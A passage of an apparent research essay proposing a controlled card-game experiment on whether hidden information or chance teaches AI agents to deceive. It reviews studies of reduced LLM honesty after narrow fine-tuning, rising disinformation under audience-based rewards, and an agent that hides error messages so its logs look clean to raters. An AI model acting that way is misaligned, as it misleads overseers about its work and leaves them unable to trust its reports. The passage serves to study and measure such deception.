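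This control resembles a permitted bluff because the user knows the code is flawed and has a legitimate reason to want it that way. It suggests that models can learn different things from the same output depending on what the other person agreed to. Unlike a user who requests flawed code, though, a poker opponent who has agreed to face bluffs can still be deceived by one.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. These models misbehaved on other tasks only when the trigger was present. Cards and chips might limit bluffing to games in the same way, but these models were also trained on secure code without the trigger, so they could learn that the trigger mattered. A model trained only on games has no such contrast, because its training includes no ordinary conversations. Even if it did learn to bluff only when there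 were signs of a game, it might also bluff in any task with points and opponents.

### How much flawed data does it take?

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether narrow training on bad answers also makes models dishonest. They fine-tuned models on answers about programming, mathematics and medicine. Each subject had three datasets of the same size, one of correct answers, one of subtly flawed answers and one of severely flawed answers.

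Two tests, MASK and DeceptionBench, measured honesty. In MASK, the model first answers a plain question, to establish what it believes, and is then pressured to give a false answer. It counts as dishonest if it contradicts its first answer. DeceptionBench also examines the model's written reasoning and counts cases where the final answer contradicts what the model believes. The deception rates for Llama 3.1 8B on DeceptionBench were as follows.

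| Subject | Correct answers | Subtle flaws | Severe flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| **Mathematics** | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| **Medicine** | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The untrained model's rate was 26.9%. Every flawed dataset produced a higher rate than correct answers in the same subject did, although the difference was tiny for subtle errors in mathematics.

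Training on correct answers is an important control because fine-tuning can change honesty scores whatever the data. On MASK's questions about statistics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% for honesty before training. It scored between 9% and 15% after training on correct answers, and between 2% and 9% after training on flawed ones. Most of the drop also occurred with correct answers, so a comparison with only the untrained model would overstate the effect of the errors.

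The study is best known for showing that a very small share of flawed data can make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues mixed flawed medical answers into Alpaca, an ordinary dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. When flawed answers made up 1% of the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25% lower for honesty on one part of MASK than it did before this training, and more than 30% lower than a model trained on Alpaca alone. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

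The result was weaker in Llama, which scored 50.4% on the same part of MASK after training with 1% flawed data. The untrained model scored 47.8%, and the model trained on Alpaca alone scored 62.8%.

An appendix also gives DeceptionBench results for Qwen2.5-7B when the flawed answers were mixed into Dolly, another ordinary dataset. The table compares these with the Alpaca results on the same test, where higher rates mean more deception.

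| Flawed answers in the mixture | Deception rate with Alpaca | Deception rate with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9% | 25.2% |
| **2%** | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| **5%** | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| **10%** | 26.1% | 22.9% |
| **20%** | 26.3% | 25.4% |
| **30%** | not reported | 19.2% |
| **50%** | not reported | 25.4% |

The model's deception rate before fine-tuning was 21.7%. With Alpaca, deception rose as the share of flawed answers grew. With Dolly, the model trained on no flawed answers was more deceptive than four of the six trained on some, and about as deceptive as the other two. DeceptionBench has 180 questions, so each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Many of these differences could therefore be noise.

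The Dolly results are consistent with the MASK result because the two tests measure different things. On MASK, Hu and colleagues also found lower honesty with as little as 2% flawed data mixed into Dolly. But whether a small amount of bad data makes a model dishonest depends on the model, the ordinary data it is mixed with and the test. Training a model on poker and then testing it on a single measure of honesty could give an equally misleading answer.

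None of these datasets rewarded the model for fooling anyone. The results are evidence that narrow training can affect honesty elsewhere, but not that practice at bluffing does.

### Learning to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models with a reward closer to that of a game. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who each chose between two messages about the same product, politician or story. The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

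The table shows how often GPT-4o found false or misleading claims in the messages before and after training by the second method.

| Kind of claim | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales pitches** | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Disinformation in campaign messages** | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Disinformation in social media posts** | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

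El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation rate on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell in the same setting, even though audiences came to prefer its posts. In sales, they report a 14% increase in misrepresentation for Llama, which is about three extra pitches among 1,024.

They attribute the increases to competition, but one of their results makes this doubtful. When Qwen was trained only on the preferred sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet audiences chose its new pitches over the old ones only 50.08% of the time, about what chance would produce. A researcher could separate the effect of competition from the other effects of fine-tuning by training a second model on messages chosen at random.

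Hu and colleagues' experiment with simulated therapy patients also found more deception, although messages did not compete. Patients chatted with an assistant and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the assistant on the highest-rated ones. They varied the share of "biased" patients, who approved of answers supporting harmful wishes, such as a recovering alcoholic's wish to start drinking again. The assistant's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% with no biased patients, 30.5% with 10% biased patients, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% when every patient was biased. The small changes could be noise, but the largest suggests that approval alone might be enough to encourage deception.

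El and Zou's sales task also contains hidden information. The model reads the product description, while the simulated customers see only the two pitches. A false claim can therefore win a customer, as a bluff can win a pot, because the other side can't see the truth. A researcher could test whether misrepresentation still increases when customers also see the description, which would remove the hidden information but keep the competition.

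### When the person giving the reward cannot see everything

Ordinary training can create the same imbalance without a game or a rival. Companies often train language models on human ratings of their answers, and the raters may see only part of what a model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings must produce an agent that makes its work look better than it is, spends effort on making a good impression, or does both.

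Suppose, for example, that an agent has to install a program, and a person reads the log and gives 1 point if it looks clean and 0 if it shows an error. A careful method works 80% of the time, and the log shows an error whenever it fails. A quick method works only 50% of the time, but the agent hides the error messages, so the log always looks clean.

| What the person can see | Average rating for the careful method | Average rating for the quick method |
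|---|---|---|
| **The log only** | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Whether the program works** | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the person sees only the log, training will favour the quick method. The agent would be deceiving the person under our working definition, because hiding the errors earns a higher rating only if the person believes a clean log means success.

Suspicion alone does not give the agent a reason to switch to the careful method. Suppose the person learns that the agent always uses the quick method and now gives a clean log only 0.5 points. The person is no longer mistaken about how often the program works. But the quick method earns 0.5 on average, while the careful method would earn only $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, because the person can't tell its clean logs from the others. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, a player can make a false announcement useless by ignoring it.

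In this example, the agent benefits from hiding errors because even careful work sometimes fails by chance, and only the agent sees when it does. Hidden information and chance both matter. If the person could see whether the program worked, the careful method would earn more. If the careful method always worked, its log would be as clean as the log of the method that hides errors, and a trusting person would rate both methods equally.

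## Which control conditions would separate the two sources?

To separate the effects of hidden information and chance, a researcher would have to train separate groups of agents on games with hidden information only, chance only, both, or neither, and then test all the agents for deception in the same way. No published study appears to have done this, so the experiment below is a proposal.

### Five versions of one card game

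The agents would play a variant of Kuhn poker in which each player has their own jack, queen and king. Each player's cards lie in a row, and the players use them one at a time over three hands. The ante and the bet are one chip each, as before, and players with equal cards split the pot. Nobody turns over a hidden card until all three hands are over, because a player who saw two of the opponent's cards would know the third.

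A separate group of agents would train on each of five versions of a card game, which differ only in who sets the order of the cards and who sees them before betting.

| Version | Who orders the cards | Who sees a card before the betting | Chance moves | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private-card** | A shuffle | Its owner | Yes | Yes |
| **Open-card** | A shuffle | Both players | Yes | No |
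| **Blind-card** | A shuffle | Nobody | Yes | No |
| **Secret-order** | The players | Its owner | No | Yes |
| **Public-order** | The players | Both players | No | No |

In the last two versions, the players take turns laying down their cards, either face down or face up. If they laid them face up at the same time, each would choose without knowing the other's choice, which would bring back some hidden information. A shared deck wouldn't work either, because a player choosing from it would see which cards the opponent had taken.

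A sensible player in the secret-order version would vary the order of their cards, so the opponent would face much the same uncertainty as in the private-card version, even though the secret-order version has no chance move.

Before training any agents, the experimenter should solve these small games by computer to check that players gain about as much from bluffing in the private-card version as in the secret-order version. The reasoning from Kuhn poker applies within a single hand. But the three hands are linked, because a player who has used their king can't use it again, and this could change how much they gain from bluffing.

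The public-order version may also be too easy. With three cards each, trained agents would soon find the best moves and get the same result every game, which would leave them nothing to learn from. Using more cards would help, as long as all five versions used the same number.

### A test outside the game

Comparing how often the groups lie about their cards during training would not answer the question. Suppose players could say "I have a king" before betting. In the open-card and public-order versions, the opponent can see whether this is true. In the blind-card version, the speaker doesn't know, and a sensible opponent would realize that. In all three, the speaker knows nothing about the cards that the opponent doesn't, so a false claim can't mislead a sensible opponent. The rules alone would therefore guarantee more successful lying in the games with hidden information, so that difference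 wouldn't show that hidden information causes agents to learn deception.

All five groups should therefore take the same transfer test before and after training. For language models, the test could be a set of conversations in which the model advises a customer choosing between two suppliers. Only the model has read the inspection reports, and it earns more if the customer picks the worse supplier. The experimenter would first ask the model which supplier is better, to exclude honest mistakes. A separate program would then read only the model's message and estimate which supplier is better. The message would count as deceptive if it raised the probability the program assigns to the worse supplier being better.

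In some of the conversations, the model would send its message after the customer had decided, when misleading the customer earns nothing, as in the reversed games of Taylor and Bergen. If a model misled the customer just as often in these, its messages would probably not be deception in the sense used here. A random draw would decide which supplier is better in half of the conversations, and a person would have decided it in the other half. Otherwise one group might deceive more only because the test resembled its training game.

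Small networks that can't read would need a different test, such as a signalling game with the same buttons for every group. The receiver must also have some reason to believe the messages, since a rational receiver would otherwise ignore an opponent's messages.

An experiment with people shows how to avoid this problem. In each of 20 rounds of Ettinger and Jehiel's *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016), a sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver guessed the number and then found out whether the message was true. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people, who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the right answer. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

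A human sender could therefore gain by imitating a machine for four rounds and lying in the fifth. People did this 27.5% of the time, compared with about 15% in the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel calculated. Senders who used this tactic earned an average of 362 points over the first five rounds, while those who lied earlier averaged 297. Of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 59% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth round, and only 24% became more cautious in that round.

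The original game gave each human sender a budget of 9 to 11 lies, so it mainly measured when people lied rather than whether they were willing to. Removing the budget made little difference, with 28% using the tactic. Other changes had effects that the theory did not predict.

| Version of the game | Used the tactic | Predicted at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 27.5% | 15% |
| **One sender in ten is a machine** | 25% | 7.5% |
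| **Fifth round counts ten times as much** | 19% | 18% |
| **Game ends after the fifth round** | 5% | 15% |

Ending the game early had by far the largest effect, though the theory predicts no change. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that they have no good explanation for this. A difference in length between training games could likewise affect deception more than the factors under study, so all five versions of the card game should have the same number of hands.

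### What would each explanation predict?

If only one source mattered, the rate of deception on the transfer test would change as follows after training.

| Source of the deception | Private-card | Secret-order | Open-card | Blind-card | Public-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden information** | rises | rises | no change | no change | no change |
| **Chance** | rises | no change | rises | rises | no change |
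| **The combination of both** | rises | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| **Competition itself** | rises | rises | rises | rises | rises |

The blind-card group also helps test whether ignorance of the opponent's card, rather than having a secret of one's own, leads to deception. Agents in this group have to bet without knowing that card, as do agents in the private-card and secret-order groups. If deception rose in these three groups but not in the open-card group, ignorance might be the cause.

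Real results would probably be less tidy, so the experimenter needs measures that allow for several causes at once. Let $p$ be a group's rate of deception on the transfer test after training. The main effect of hidden information is the average difference it makes with and without chance:

$$H=\tfrac12\big[(p_{\text{private}}-p_{\text{open}})+(p_{\text{secret}}-p_{\text{public}})\big].$$

The main effect of chance is the average difference that a shuffle makes with and without hidden information:

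$$C=\tfrac12\big[(p_{\text{private}}-p_{\text{secret}})+(p_{\text{open}}-p_{\text{public}})\big].$$

The interaction measures whether hidden information matters more when there is also chance:

$$I=(p_{\text{private}}-p_{\text{open}})-(p_{\text{secret}}-p_{\text{public}}).$$

The main effects can mislead on their own. Suppose the private-card group deceives 15% of the time and the other three groups 5%. Hidden information and chance then increase deception only when they occur together, and the interaction $I$ is 10 percentage points. The main effects $H$ and $C$ are still 5 points each, which could be misread as showing that each source causes some deception by itself. If the private-card and secret-order groups both deceived 15% of the time and the other two groups 5%, $H$ would be 10 points, and $C$ and $I$ would both be 0.

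Whether the two factors interact also depends on the scale. Suppose the rates are 5% for public-order, 10% each for open-card and secret-order, and 20% for private-card. Measured in differences, the interaction is 5 percentage points. Measured in ratios, there is no interaction, because each factor doubles the rate whether or not the other is present. The experimenter should decide whether to compare differences or ratios before seeing the results.

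The test before training shows whether deception rose or fell in each group. If the private-card group deceives more than the open-card group after training, the private-card group might have become more deceptive, or the open-card group might have become more honest. The formulas above don't distinguish these cases because they use only the rates after training.

### Keeping the rest of the training equal

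Agents play the five versions differently, so the versions differ in more than hidden information and chance. For example, some produce more variable rewards than others. In Kuhn poker with the original deck, sound players with open cards win or lose 1 chip, so the standard deviation of the payoff is 1. With blind cards, players who bet and call every hand win or lose 2 chips, so it is 2. With private cards, it is between about 1.2 and 1.4 at equilibrium, depending on how often the first player bluffs. If the groups then differed on the transfer test, the cause might be the variability of the rewards or a preference for risk that the agents learned from it.

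A fair side bet on a coin toss can equalise the swings without changing the average reward. The variances of independent bets add up, so raising a standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\tau$ takes a side bet that wins or loses

$$\sqrt{\tau^2-\sigma^2}.$$

To go from 1 to 2, the agent must win or lose $\sqrt3$ chips, or about 1.73. The experimenter would have to recalculate this amount during training because the swings change as the agents learn.

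But the side bet is itself a chance move, so adding it to the secret-order or public-order version would introduce chance into a version designed to exclude it. The side bet suits the three shuffled versions, which already contain chance. For the other two, the experimenter could train an extra public-order group with the side bet and compare it with the ordinary public-order group. If both groups scored the same on the transfer test, swings in reward probably would not explain differences between the other groups.

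It is easier to give the groups equal training than equal skill. They can all play the same number of games and write about the same amount of text, but the blind-card version has so little to learn that its agents may practise less reasoning. Reasoning skill could matter because the better reasoners among Taylor and Bergen's models also tended to adjust their false claims more to the situation. The experimenter could give all groups a separate reasoning test during training, then compare their deception both after the same number of games and at the same reasoning score. The groups may differ in skill in the first comparison and in training time in the second. If both comparisons showed the same difference in deception, skill would be a less likely explanation for it.

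Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on correct answers can change its honesty, even though the training data contains nothing dishonest. Measuring this effect would need an extra private-card group whose rewards do not depend on its play. The experimenter could copy these rewards from another training run and shuffle them, so that wins and losses were as common as usual. If this group became as deceptive as the ordinary private-card group, the change would not have come from learning that bluffing is rewarded.

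In another private-card group, the players would share payoffs. Both might earn a chip whenever the player with the higher card won the pot, and lose one otherwise. The cards would still be random and hidden, but misrepresenting a card would hurt both players. Sharing payoffs removes competition, but it may also teach honesty, since the players gain by letting each other know what they have. A lower rate of deception than in the ordinary group could mean that competition encourages deception or that cooperation discourages it. The group with unrelated rewards would help to distinguish these explanations, because its players have no reason to learn either deception or honesty.

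To test the effect of competition alone, the experimenter would also need a group with shared payoffs in the public-order version. Nobody can mislead a sound player about the cards in that version, so if agents with opposed payoffs became more deceptive than agents with shared payoffs, practice at bluffing could not be the reason.

Prompts for language models also need neutral wording, so that the models don't just repeat what people write about poker. The experimenter could call the cards "tokens" and describe a bet as "adding one point". Taylor and Bergen labelled the options in their games "A" and "B", and presented the instructions in 48 different orders, three times each. Doing the same here would keep experimenters from mistaking a quirk of one order for an effect of hidden information.

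The description of an opponent can affect how often people bluff. Palomäki, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?*, had 502 people play simulated poker hands against opponents represented by avatars. Participants bluffed about 6% more often at tables where all the avatars were female. The instructions for every group should therefore describe the other player in the same words. Since a model might recognise poker even without the usual terms, the experimenter should also ask it afterwards what the game resembled.

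### Does it matter who the opponent is?

In self-play, agents trained on different versions of the game face different kinds of opponents, and these opponents keep changing as they learn. If an agent instead played against a program with fixed responses, any change in its play would have to come from its own learning.

A fixed program that played an equilibrium strategy would be a poor opponent for teaching an agent to bluff, because a first player with a jack would do equally well by betting or checking. If the program called with a queen a quarter of the time instead of a third, betting a jack would be worth $-0.875$ and checking it $-1$, so the agent could learn that bluffing loses less on average.

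Experiments with people suggest that replacing an opponent in this way could change how players decide to bluff without changing how often they bluff. Carter, Bowling and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played a simple poker game against a person or a computer (*A Distinct Role of the Temporal-parietal Junction in Predicting Socially Guided Decisions*, 2012). According to Live Science's *Brain Region Turns on in Social Situations*, the 18 volunteers met their human opponent beforehand and knew which games were against the computer. They bluffed 54% of the time on average. A human opponent's previous move influenced their bluffing more than a computer's did. Activity in the temporal-parietal junction, a region at the side of the brain, helped predict what they would do next, but only when they played against the person.

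In *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition*, Piva, Zhang and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with 20 pairs of people sitting face to face. One player got a high or low card and could bet or fold. The other had no card and decided whether to call. Each person played 40 hands against their partner and 40 against a computer with a fixed strategy.

| | Human opponent | Computer opponent |
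|---|---|---|
| **Average final score** | 27.1 points | 28.2 points |
| **Correlation between a player's choice and the opponent's previous move** | 0.19 | 0.07 |

People bet and folded about as often in both conditions, took about as long to decide, and rated the two opponents as similarly difficult. Only their reaction to the opponent's last move differed measurably. An experimenter who recorded only bluffing rates would have concluded that the opponent made no difference.

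The computer differed from the human opponents in two ways: it wasn't a person, and it never adapted. *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* (Ogawa and Kameda, 2019) separated these differences by adding a program that learned. Thirty students played a form of Matching Pennies in which a win with one option paid 60 yen and a win with the other paid 20. They played 48 rounds each against a fellow student, a program with fixed equilibrium probabilities, and a program that tried to predict their choices, and they knew which opponent they were facing.

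The students chose the 60-yen option about as often against the learning program as against the person, and at a different rate against the fixed program. Those who chose it often against the person also tended to choose it often against the learning program, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation between their choices against the person and against the fixed program was only 0.20. But with 30 students, a standard test of the difference between these two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

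If the result holds, people respond more to whether an opponent adapts than to whether it is human. The fixed program in the proposed experiment might then give players less reason to think about their opponent's beliefs. It would make sense to train one private-card group against the fixed program and another against a program that learns.

### Replacing the opponent with a lottery

The matched lottery goes further by removing the opponent. Suppose an agent with a jack bets against the fixed program that calls with a queen a quarter of the time. The agent wins 1 chip with probability 3/8 and loses 2 with probability 5/8. In the lottery version, the agent makes the same bet with the same card, but a random device determines the outcome with the same probabilities. The experimenter would need separate probabilities for each card and each point in the betting.

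A simple learner couldn't tell the lottery from the opponent, so this control is useful only for language models, whose instructions state which one they face. If a model trained on the lottery becomes as deceptive on the transfer test as one trained against the opponent, both probably learned something about taking risks rather than about misleading anyone.

People treat a risk differently when it comes from another person. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered participants a choice between a sure 10 dollars and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. In the trust game, another player decided which amount the gamble paid. That player earned 15 dollars by giving the participant 15 and 22 dollars by giving the participant 8, so the participant risked betrayal. In the other two versions, a draw from an urn decided the amount.

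Participants stated the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk. Someone who cared only about average earnings would answer 2/7, or about 0.29. All three versions gave the participant the same payoffs and matching odds. Nine of the 31 second players in the trust game chose the good outcome, so Bohnet and Zeckhauser put 29 winning marbles among the 100 in the urn.

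| What decided the outcome | Number of participants | Average lowest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Another player** | 31 | 0.54 |
| **An urn, with a second person also paid** | 29 | 0.32 |
| **An urn, with nobody else paid** | 25 | 0.37 |

In one of the two urn versions, a passive second person also received money. This version tests whether the higher figure in the trust game came from envy or generosity towards the other player. People's answers were similar in both urn versions, so concern about the second person's money probably does not explain the gap.

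Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to a dislike of betrayal but acknowledge that their data can't rule out other reasons, such as a dislike of giving up control. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same general pattern across six countries.

Later researchers disagree about the explanation. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that people's particular attitudes to unknown odds when the uncertainty is about other people can explain the paper's experimental findings without any fear of betrayal. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two studies with 841 participants in which the perceived odds were the same, on average, for trusting a person and for playing a lottery. Participants were more willing to risk money on the person. By contrast, *What you don’t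 know won’t hurt you* reports a substantial effect of betrayal in an experiment that varied how people learned the outcome. It also warns that a dislike of losses could have affected earlier comparisons.

These experiments differ from bluffing because the participants faced someone who might let them down, while a bluffer is trying to fool someone. But the dispute shows that setting equal odds may not be enough to make the two versions comparable. A language model might treat a player as less predictable than a device even if the true odds are the same. The experimenter should therefore state the odds in both versions and check that the model can repeat them before it chooses.

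### How many agents would the experiment need?

Suppose that one version of the game leads to a deception rate of 5% on the transfer test and another leads to 15%. By convention, experimenters often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The number of independent observations needed in each group is then about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

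where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 5% and 15%, this gives $7.84\times0.175/0.01$, or about 137.

Testing an interaction takes more observations because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two. If the private-card group deceives 15% of the time and the other three groups 5%, the numerator grows from 0.175 to 0.27, and each group needs about 212 observations. The four groups in the formula would need about 850 in total, and the blind-card group another 212. If the private-card rate were only 10%, each group would need about 730.

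These numbers are valid only if every observation is independent, and thousands of answers from one trained agent are not. Two agents trained on the same game could develop quite different habits by chance, because of the random starting values in their networks, the order of the games or the cards in early hands. Carter and colleagues' volunteers also varied widely, with bluffing rates from 29% to 73% in the same game. Comparing one person from each of two groups could therefore show a gap of 44 percentage points even if the groups did not differ. Having those two people play more hands would measure their own habits more precisely but would provide no information about the rest of their groups.

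Thousands of hands from one agent count as one training run. With only one agent per version of the game, the experimenter could not tell the effect of the game from chance differences between training runs, however small the margins of error looked.

More answers from each agent do help a little if there are also several agents. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between training runs. An agent that answers $m$ questions is then worth about

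$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. If each run produced an agent that either always deceived or never did, $\rho$ would be 1 and a thousand answers would be worth the same as one. The table gives the number of runs needed for each version to reach 212 independent observations when every agent answers 1,000 questions.

| Share of variation between runs ($\rho$) | What 1,000 answers from one agent are worth | Training runs needed per version |
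|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 91 observations | 3 |
| **0.1** | 10 observations | 22 |
| **0.5** | 2 observations | 107 |
| **1** | 1 observation | 212 |

The figure of three runs is too low, because the experimenter could not estimate $\rho$ reliably from so few. A pilot study with perhaps ten runs of the private-card version would show roughly how much the agents vary. Small networks need so little compute that the experimenter could train them hundreds of times, but a hundred runs per version would take a lot of compute for a large language model, especially with all the control groups.

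To save money, the experimenter could train small networks on every version and control, then repeat only the most informative comparisons with language models. The private-card, open-card, secret-order and public-order groups would have to stay, because measuring the interaction requires all four. The experimenter should also use more than one starting model. Hundreds of runs from the same language model share everything it learned beforehand, so they can show how training changes that model but not whether another would change in the same way.
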